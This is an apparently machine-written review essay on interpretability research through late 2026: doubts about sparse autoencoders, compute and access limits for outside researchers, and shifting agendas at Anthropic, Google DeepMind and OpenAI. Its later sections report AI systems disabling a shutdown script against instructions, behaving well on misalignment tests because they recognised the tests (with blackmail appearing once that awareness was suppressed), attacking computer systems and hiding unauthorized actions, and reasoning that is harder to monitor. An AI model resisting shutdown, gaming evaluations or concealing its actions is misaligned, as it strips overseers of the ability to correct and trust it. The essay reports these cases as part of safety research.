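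Korznikov and colleagues later tested whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others, and trained four SAE designs on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most common ones, while TopK recovered 43%.

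The researchers then used real language models and held parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on an automated measure of how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on a standard probing test, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on editing a model's knowledge. In one version, the features could still move a fair distance from their random starting points, so those SAEs may have learned something real from training. But if both kinds of SAE score almost the same on standard tests, years of better scores on those tests are weak evidence that SAEs were getting closer to the model's own concepts.

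This complicates the cascade story, in which public evidence corrects a crowd's mistakes. SAE researchers published plenty of evidence, but much of it did not measure what a person choosing a research topic needed to know. Negative evidence was also scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding "surprisingly few negative results" on practical tasks before its own.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

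Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples, so researchers can use one without already having a property in mind. The clearest successes of SAEs have been in discovery. Besides the entity-recognition features, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits SAEs with helping to reveal that models plan ahead and, in one exercise, to identify a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

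In the DeepMind team's probing tests, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked and found that only the harmless dataset contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by learning punctuation. The researchers fixed the data, and aren't sure they would have noticed the problem with ordinary probes alone.

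Claims that SAEs help with discovery need baselines too, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws without using an SAE, by looking at the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. An SAE may still be quicker, or suggest ideas that the simpler method would miss, but a list of interesting discoveries can't establish either.

### Herding and its rivals

The history has some features of a cascade. The early supporters were prominent, much of the field followed, and few people published reasons for doubt. But at least three other explanations also have some support.

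The first explanation is that SAEs were worth pursuing given what researchers knew at the time, even though the results disappointed. Early adopters could read the features, and the method kept working when companies scaled it to much larger models. Even a small chance of making every model readable would have justified a lot of work. Smith and colleagues say that the field's investment made most sense given the hope that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. This explains why researchers started working on SAEs, but it explains less well why most of the careful comparisons with ordinary probes came so late, since such probes needed little compute and researchers had used them for years.

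Free tools are another reason to choose the same method as everyone else. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish this from a cascade because the two respond differently to bad news. Shared tools become more valuable as more people use them, so the habit of using them grows stronger, whereas a cascade stays fragile however many people join it. The results of early 2025 were much stronger public signals than it takes to break a cascade in their model. The DeepMind team changed course, but many others carried on. A catalogue of AI safety research in 2025 still listed 44 papers on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes SAEs. This was more than for any other interpretability agenda, with reverse engineering next at 33. Some of those researchers must have started before the bad news, and the count doesn't separate criticisms of SAEs from improvements to them. Even so, such persistence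 looks more like the effect of shared tools and skills than of a fragile cascade.

SAE projects also suited newcomers. Korznikov and colleagues trained each SAE in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, using free software. A student could change one rule in the design, plot a new curve and have the kind of novel result that conferences reward. These modest requirements also helped the sceptics. The two lead researchers on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* did the work as trainees in Neel Nanda's stream at MATS.

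The most plausible account combines these explanations. Good early results from respected groups drew researchers in, free tools and easy projects kept them there, and metrics that couldn't reveal failure delayed the correction. Copying probably drew in more, but the evidence for it is indirect, mostly one team's recollections and counts of papers, which don't show whether researchers set aside their own doubts because others seemed confident.

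### After the correction

SAE research continued in 2026. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) surveys 138 studies, some from as late as September that year. Its practical advice is close to the DeepMind team's earlier conclusions. Researchers who want to detect a known property should start with an ordinary probe, and those who want to control a model's output should try simple steering directions before using an SAE. An SAE is more attractive for exploring many questions with one set of features.

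One comparison tested whether steering could make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. A simple steering vector scored 84.5, and the SAE version scored 42.3. The researchers applied the two methods at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Some of the criticism turned out to be too harsh. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that SAEs had done badly on AxBench partly because of poor labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts by topic, and matched each tag to a feature that was active mainly on posts with that tag. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score that Wu and colleagues had reported, but still fell short of prompting. The comparison favours SAEs somewhat, because the procedure kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, while the original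 benchmark drew its concepts at random. Prompting also did better on the new topics than on the original benchmark, so the new topics may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to a model and see more use for it in research than in products.

People can also herd away from a method. A researcher who drops SAEs only because a famous team did is behaving like the third person in the cascade model. The DeepMind team reduced this risk by publishing its data and doubts along with its decision.

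Activation verbalisers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words, are the most likely next fashion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the company learned a great deal from tools such as SAEs, but that these tools "don't speak for themselves". Its alternative trains one language model to turn an activation into a written explanation and another to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The full paper is *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). Subhash Kantamneni, one of its lead authors, also led the study that found so little use for SAE probes.

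Parts of the SAE story are repeating with natural language autoencoders. A leading company introduced the method, training again aims at reconstruction, and the tools are free. Neuronpedia (2026), the website that hosts the Gemma Scope features, offers a demonstration and invites people to submit their own autoencoders. Reconstruction is again an imperfect guide. The explanations account for 60–80% of the variance in the activations, but they sometimes include false details, such as naming a king who doesn't appear in a text about his dynasty.

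Practical tests came much earlier this time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. They also gave the method to AI agents that had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents with other tools.

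Researchers also questioned this approach early. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which appeared before Anthropic's method, tested older verbalisers against a baseline language model that saw the original text but none of the activations. On some tasks, the verbalisers' descriptions seemed to add nothing to what the text revealed. A verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it can guess what an activation probably contains without reading much from it. Anthropic's auditing test is harder to pass by guessing from the text, but Anthropic both designed the method and ran the comparison.

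## Access to compute and to frontier models

Interpretability researchers need four scarce resources: computing power, the weights and activations of the models they study, data such as training text and transcripts of real use, and engineers who can run experiments on very large models. AI companies have all four for their own models, while most outside groups lack at least one. Free sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were popular partly because few groups had the computing power to train a full set themselves.

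### What experiments cost

Probes take little compute to train because they have few parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, the activations for one token at one layer are a list of 2,304 numbers, so a linear probe has 2,304 weights and one constant. An SAE that converts the same list into about 16,000 features and back has about 75 million weights.

Even a probe for a leading commercial model needs only modest hardware to train. For *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran Google's model on their examples, saved one layer's activations and trained probes on machines much smaller than those that run the model. The probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much as training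 on short ones, so the team designed probes that learn from short inputs and still work on long ones.

A steering vector needs no training and very little text. Even averaging activations over 1,000 responses of 200 tokens each requires only 200,000 tokens, whereas each SAE in Gemma Scope was trained on at least 4 billion.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training one SAE takes about 24 hours on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Training a full suite, with SAEs for every layer, takes far more computing power. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 2,000 SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Their figures imply that training one SAE with 131,000 features took about a day on eight of Google's TPU chips. The whole project took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and about 22 petabytes (22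 million gigabytes) of disk space. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, needed about 110 petabytes, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

Tools for tracing circuits across layers require even more compute. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that such a tool needs connections between every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. They trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of tool Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models (270 million and 1 billion parameters).

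### Engineers who can work at scale

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from February 2026, describes how the startup collected activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire wanted one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens in order to train an SAE. The model was too big for one GPU, so the engineers spread it over eight. Programs that run such models save time by merging tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cutting long texts into chunks, so the activations come out jumbled. Copying them directly from the GPU also slows the model badly. The engineers modified one of these programs, SGLang, to hold the activations briefly in spare GPU memory, move them to disk in the background and record which text each one came from.

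The modified program processed 14,000 tokens a second on each eight-GPU machine, so ten machines could finish the job in six hours. A simpler method would have taken closer to a week on the same hardware. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Storage depends more on the length of each list of activations than on the model's parameter count. Gemma 2 9B is less than a hundredth of this model's size, but its activations for 8 billion tokens take up about 110 terabytes uncompressed, which is slightly more per token.

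The run took about 480 GPU-hours, which would cost less than $1,500 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Many university groups could pay that, but fewer have people who can write the software. Goodfire trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model as it reasoned.

Goodfire's account ends with a job advertisement, so the company had a reason to stress engineering. But Kramár and colleagues also had to build their own system for loading long inputs, which made their chips about five times as productive. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes checking every token of a live model as practical only when engineers build the probe into the program that runs the model. An outside group that designs such a probe for a closed model needs the model's operator to install it.

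### Closed models and small models

Orgad and colleagues point out that safety concerns about the most powerful models motivate much interpretability research, yet outside researchers often can't get those models' weights, which the field's methods require. They can test how a closed model behaves, but to look inside a model they have to choose one with open weights.

Many interpretability researchers choose to study small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model used in each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, that model scored below 40%, even though much better open-weight models were available. A laboratory with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion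 parameters, but a model with 530 billion needs a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines, just to load.

The survey supports the case for a service that its authors built, and it doesn't show why each team chose its model. A small model can be better for a controlled experiment. Orgad and colleagues accept this but warn that the results may not transfer. For example, many studies of language models examine only the next token, while real users ask for whole answers.

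### Training data and transcripts

Outsiders with a model's weights still usually lack its training data. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Without the data, a researcher who finds a strange feature can't search for the training examples that caused it. Anthropic's researchers did such a search when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Exceptions include a Swiss public consortium, which released the weights, data and code of its national model.

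Companies also have records of how people use their products. Kramár and colleagues checked their probes for false alarms on user traffic with personal details removed. They judged whether an attack had succeeded by comparing Gemini's answer with one from an unreleased version without safety training.

Outside researchers often have to find substitutes for companies' transcripts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that flag conversations that could lead to significant harm. They trained the probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on public datasets, including medical records and red-teaming prompts. Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved its performance significantly. If this holds more widely, a company could help outside researchers considerably by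 sharing a few dozen suitable transcripts.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla puts the average gap at about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds a longer gap in cybersecurity, a major safety concern.

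The gap hasn't narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release in November 2026. But the frontier advanced a long way between those releases, so outsiders can now study much more capable systems. Studying these systems is enough to answer many general questions, such as whether a type of probe still works when a model reasons at length, but not to explain a particular closed model, because two models with the same score may work differently inside. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the most advanced systems could be longer.

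Downloading a model is much easier than studying it. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so studying its internals takes hardware and software like Goodfire's. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (October 2026) tested a new SAE method on Gemma 2 2B, a model from 2024. That was a sensible choice for comparing the method with Gemma Scope's SAEs, but it illustrates how free tools can keep researchers working on old models. For many outside groups, computing power and engineering now limit research more than the supply of strong open weights does.

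### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), based at Northeastern University, lets researchers run experiments on large open-weight models without their own hardware. The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million award for NDIF, according to *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, published by NCSA, the supercomputing centre that hosts it. HigherGov, which tracks federal grants, listed $6.2 million as committed by August 2025 for the project, which runs from May 2024 to April 2028.

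A user writes a short program with NNsight, a free library. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons to a high value, which made the model continue with "lie". The user's computer sends the instructions to NDIF, which applies them to a copy of the model that is already running and returns only the results the user asked for. Many people can share one copy because each user's changes affect only their own experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that experiments on models with at least 3 billion parameters ran faster this way than on their own computing cluster.

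By 2026, NDIF was open and free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one, though anyone can run the NNsight library on their own machines. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four older A40s each. It also counts more than 110 papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Some of those researchers may have used only NNsight, so the count probably overstates use of the shared hardware.

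The largest models on NDIF's list are Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. Both are well behind the best open-weight models of late 2026, though users can ask NDIF to load others. NDIF's capacity also suits short experiments better than large data collection. Even at Goodfire's speed, collecting activations for 3 billion tokens would occupy the only H200 machine for about 60 hours.

### Company access and released tools

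NDIF can't offer closed models unless their owners cooperate. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could use the same design to let outsiders read and change activations while the weights stay on company servers. Bau Lab's *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents this as a compromise between keeping a model closed and giving up control of it. The technology is probably not the main obstacle, since Anthropic built Garçon, an internal tool for inspecting large models remotely, years ago. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that access to a model's internals could help attackers find its weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered outside researchers free credits for their commercial services, but the credits only pay for prompts and answers and don't give access to activations.

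Companies have been more willing to give away tools for open-weight models. *Llama Scope* (2024) presents a free suite of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and compares it with the companies' own SAEs. Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 34 million features and OpenAI's for GPT-4 had up to 16 million, but each company covered only a single layer of a closed model. The free suites available to outsiders, for Llama and Gemma, cover every layer of much smaller and weaker models, with at most about 1 million features per SAE.

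Researchers use these free releases. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) tests released SAEs for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, which made it unnecessary to train a suite for each. But the lab that releases the SAEs chooses the models and the method. Gemma Scope 2 stops at 27 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind released it after cutting back its own basic research on SAEs. Researchers also still need compute to use SAEs they didn't have to train. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* advises people tracing circuits to consider the versions with fewer features, because the compute required can grow very large on bigger models.

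### Do small budgets favour pragmatic work?

Probes and steering vectors need little compute, so a group with little money would probably choose pragmatic work. McKenzie and colleagues' project fits this prediction. Their probes, applied to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, matched medium-sized language models at flagging risky conversations while using about a millionth of the compute. But pragmatic work also needs baselines, which take more compute than the method itself. The same team fine-tuned whole models of up to 12 billion parameters for comparison. The comparison mattered because, with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the risky ones and the best language model caught 55%.

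Ambitious work can take even less compute if the model is tiny. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* studies when SAEs can recover a model's true features, and training and testing a toy model for it took about 30 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The experiments on Gemma activations in *SplInterp* (2025), another theoretical study of SAEs, took three to seven minutes. Tiny models are also the easiest to try to explain completely. Labs with large budgets sometimes choose small models too. Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper used a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and OpenAI's weight-sparse models were also small, although both companies had much larger models available.

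A tight budget therefore limits model size more clearly than it determines the goal. But the two kinds of work scale differently. Probing still takes little compute as models grow, while the compute needed to trace circuits across layers rises steeply. A group with little money that insists on studying a large model will lean towards pragmatic work, and one that accepts a toy model can afford either kind. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues didn't sort their 184 papers by goal, so their survey can't show which choice is more common. NDIF's users could be a better test. If money had been shaping their goals, and not just their choice of model, their research questions should change once they can use large models for free.

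## How the agendas of frontier AI companies shifted, 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies have the model weights, computing power and engineers that most outside groups lack, so limited resources explain less about the goals their researchers choose. In 2023, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were trying to reverse-engineer neural networks, and OpenAI planned to have AI systems do much of the work of explaining them. By December 2026, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams had moved towards practical safety work, and OpenAI was turning to outsiders for some of its own practical safety work.

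### Google DeepMind's change of goal

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reported that it had tried to explain how a small language model recalls which sport an athlete plays, but had not worked out how the lookup itself happens. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), then cut back in early 2025 after SAEs performed worse than simpler probes. By July 2025, when he recorded an interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda thought the field had a high chance of a moderate effect on safety, rather than the low chance of an enormous effect he had earlier hoped for. He no longer saw a way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy AI as capable as people.

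On December 1, 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They dropped complete reverse-engineering as the team's goal, and they concede that this is, in a strictly technical sense, giving up. They turned instead to problems that they think someone has to solve before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They choose the ones where experience working inside models is an advantage.

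The team's work used to be both mechanistic and aimed at explanation, but now it needs to be only one of these, so its researchers may steer a model without explaining it or explain its behavior without examining its internals. For open-ended projects, they try to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working. They then look for an objective task that would confirm what they think they have learned, and if they can't find one, they try something else.

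The team used very different methods from its old ones when it investigated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal, and a message warned that the machine would shut down when the model requested the next problem. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Methods that use a model's internals need a lot of compute on one this large, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. This reasoning seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

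*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives three reasons for the change, the first being that models have become more interesting to study. Before 2025, the idea that a model might behave differently because it recognised a test was almost entirely theoretical. Newer models behave this way without being specially trained to. Researchers can also train a known flaw into a model and check whether a method finds it.

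The second reason is that ambitious work, including the team's own, has progressed disappointingly. SAEs still fail to reproduce part of every activation, and larger SAEs keep finding new concepts in what smaller ones missed. Also, when a researcher disables one component of a network, others compensate, so the experiment doesn't show cleanly what the component did. The team suspects that a network consists of some clear structure plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb. It thinks the field's successes have come from the clear structure, and that the field has made little progress on the rest.

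Third, most existing methods work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length, which is the behaviour that now matters most. A reasoning model picks each word partly at random and then builds on it, so a method that traces a single pass through the network misses most of what happens. Agents are harder still to study because they also call outside tools and react to the results.

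Only the second of these reasons is an argument against ambitious work itself, and Leo Gao of OpenAI disputes it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published within days of the Google post, Gao points out that a well-known circuit from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But Gao's circuits come from small models that OpenAI trained to be readable, while the Google team wants to know about models that people use.

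### The Sonnet 4.5 example

The Google team's main example comes from Anthropic, a competitor. Before its release in September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but about 8% when a group led by Jack Lindsey used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being tested. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had been choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

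In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), given the same week as the post, Nanda explained that the vector came from contrasting a prompt like "you're in a test" with one suggesting a conversation with a real user.

The obvious alternative was to write more realistic tests, but that is hard when the model can recognise text written by another language model. SAEs did no better than the steering vector, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have expected them to make this kind of steering easier. Nanda told the audience that ambitious reverse-engineering had been useless for the job, but the post gives more credit to the people who had done it, attributing the result to their skill in working with a model's internals.

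The 8% is better evidence that the original 0% was misleading than of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Nanda and colleagues think Anthropic's tests are contrived. They also say the vector may have contained some concepts related to misalignment, in which case removing it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though they doubt this happened. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which vector the researchers used. If they had searched for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, the score would have meant very little.

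The example also came too late to have caused the change at Google. Nanda had described his doubts about full understanding two months before Sonnet 4.5 came out, and the team says it based its view on lessons from many projects.

### Anthropic, from full understanding to investigations

Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. In October 2023, its interpretability team published a paper on its site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a small model. The team applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet the following year. By strengthening one feature, it produced a version of Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations.

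In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "doubling down" on this research. Its goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei compared the eventual tool to a brain scan. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, correct its training and scan it again.

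Amodei was less confident about the date than the company's goal might suggest. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, but he worried that extremely capable systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the features found in Claude 3 Sonnet were probably a small fraction of the total.

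A tool could meet the target of detecting most problems while leaving most of a network unexplained, much as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing how every cell works. Amodei expected the ambitious programme to produce such a tool, and most of his optimism came from circuit tracing. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they could see a feature for Dallas activate one for Texas, which combined with a feature for "capital" to produce "Austin". They had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

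Anthropic was already practising a more direct way to find problems. In its blind auditing game, one group trained a model with a hidden objective and gave four other teams the model and a sample of its training data. After investigating freely for a time, the teams learned of one of the 52 odd behaviours the objective had produced and had to explain its cause. Amodei reported that several teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

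Lindsey's audit group, which had five people in late 2025, did similar work on models that Anthropic was about to release. Circuit tracing is a slow way to explain a single answer, but the group had to find out whether a new model would misbehave. It used whatever methods worked, including features, probes and steering, and could also consult private records of the model's training.

The audit group was less strict about proxy tasks than Nanda's. Lindsey finds them useful for checking a final result but is wary of concentrating on them during the research. One project he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, and the researchers explored for a month or two without a precise goal. They found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character, and could then test whether keeping activations high along that direction made the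 model harder to jailbreak. They might have stopped long before that under the Google team's two-week rule.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic published *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), which set out new priorities for its whole interpretability team. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, it had moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

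One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's chain of thought may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another reason is the growing number of incidents to investigate. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and the company has to explain the causes to the public.

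Anthropic's team still does basic science. In *Circuits Updates* in October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved tool for reading the concepts in a model's middle layers. The original tool averages many measurements of how small changes in a layer would affect later computation, and some of those measurements are very noisy. The new version groups similar activations, measures each group separately and learns to ignore most of the groups that give poor readings. It is meant to identify the concepts a model is using at a given moment, not to catalog all of the model's parts.

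The new priorities keep Amodei's aim of detecting problems but rely less on his preferred method. Progress towards the 2027 target is hard to judge because Anthropic has not defined "most" or "reliably" in a way that outsiders could check. But the need for so many investigations after the fact suggests that the company's tools were still missing important problems in late 2026.

### OpenAI's less settled course

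In May 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of the much smaller and older GPT-2. They gave GPT-4 passages of text marked with how active a neuron was at each word, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activity on other text, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. Only a little over 1,000 of the roughly 307,000 neurons received an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

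Two months later, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Automated interpretability had a practical purpose in the plan, to search a model's internals for signs of trouble at a scale no human team could manage.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power, and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI continued its interpretability work, including sparse autoencoders for GPT-4 in June 2024 and weight-sparse models in November 2025. The team's end clearly shows that a company can withdraw support from a safety programme, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI changed what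 its interpretability researchers were trying to learn.

In Gao's essay, the next milestone for sparse models is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Gao expects that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao also suggests that researchers might connect a sparse model to an existing one to explain how the existing model handles a narrow range of text. Gao added in a comment that the essay was a personal opinion and didn't necessarily represent OpenAI's interpretability team, so it isn't a statement of the company's agenda.

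In 2026, OpenAI's dealings with other organisations gave some of the clearest signs of its interests. That summer, its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with the interpretability startup Goodfire during that period.

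OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Their staff will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Those rules are especially important for Goodfire, because OpenAI considered buying it.

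OpenAI's interest in Goodfire went beyond practical tools. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on the GPT-2 neuron study. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

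Cammarata thinks the field misread its evidence for superposition, the usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things. Superposition is the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several concepts into each one. Early researchers closely studied an image model called InceptionV1 and could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames ordinary flaws in the model's design and the weak tools of the time. When the model has later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

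If Cammarata is right about language models too, the Google team's second reason is much weaker, because superposition is one of the obstacles the team lists there. But Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 99–100% figure comes from an image model. Understanding each neuron separately would also not explain how billions of them combine when an agent works on a task for hours.

### Did evidence or incentives change the agendas?

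Teams that saw the same results responded differently at first, which suggests that evidence doesn't fully explain the shift in agendas. Google DeepMind's team published its negative results on SAEs in March 2025, and a month later Amodei promised that Anthropic would expand its work on ambitious interpretability. Anthropic may have been responding to different evidence, since its circuit-tracing results had just come out. It also had more to lose by changing course because it had made interpretability research central to the company.

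The two companies shifted closer together in time than the dates of their announcements suggest, because Lindsey describes a change that took place over the whole of the preceding year. In explaining the shift, Nanda and colleagues emphasise how little ambitious work had achieved, while Lindsey begins with how much present safety work needs interpretability. This need is difficult to classify as either evidence or incentive. When a company's model breaks into someone else's computers, researchers learn which problems matter, and the company also gains a strong incentive to have them solve the problem.

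Altman's reported interest in Cammarata, if it is more than curiosity, suggests that company leaders don't always prefer pragmatic work. A chief executive who urgently needs to know why a model misbehaved may prefer a simple tool that works now, but may also be drawn to someone who promises a full explanation. Pressure from executives could therefore favour either kind of research, depending on what they believe is possible.

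### Whether the Google team had to prove itself useful

Nanda and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google, citing their autonomy and the agreement of outsiders. Even if their work is useful to Google, that does not show that Google's wishes caused the change.

A few details support the claim of autonomy. Nanda told Wiblin that he pursued the shutdown investigation although his manager thought it was boring, and that the manager turned out to be right. The team also examined records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found some awareness of being tested, as well as strange statements such as "My trust in reality is fading". Google included a brief account of this work in the model's safety report. But Google gave up little by allowing these freedoms, so they don't show what would happen if the team's judgement conflicted with an important product.

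Outsiders' agreement is useful evidence only if they reached their view independently. One commenter on the post suspected a different influence, the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The commenter thought the movement's habit of asking which project will have the most impact might steer researchers away from fundamental science, because nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. If many of the outsiders share that habit, their agreement could reflect a common culture. But the team also credits Christopher Potts, a Stanford academic whose case for practical results draws on the history of language research. The team thanks Rohin Shah, a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, for being right about many of these points well before the rest of the team, so the idea had support inside the company too.

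Google's interests are harder to separate from the team's because the team wants influence within the company. Nanda told Wiblin that he cares about the team's credibility with decision makers, so that they will listen when it warns them about something dangerous. That goal gives the team its own reasons to be useful to Google, even if nobody orders it to be.

Former members could best confirm the team's answer, because they no longer depend on Google. A statement from them that the team had been free to continue ambitious work and chose not to would be stronger evidence than the same statement from current staff. The answer would also be more credible if the team kept its people and computing power through a long period in which it produced nothing Google could use, or if it published findings that delayed a release.

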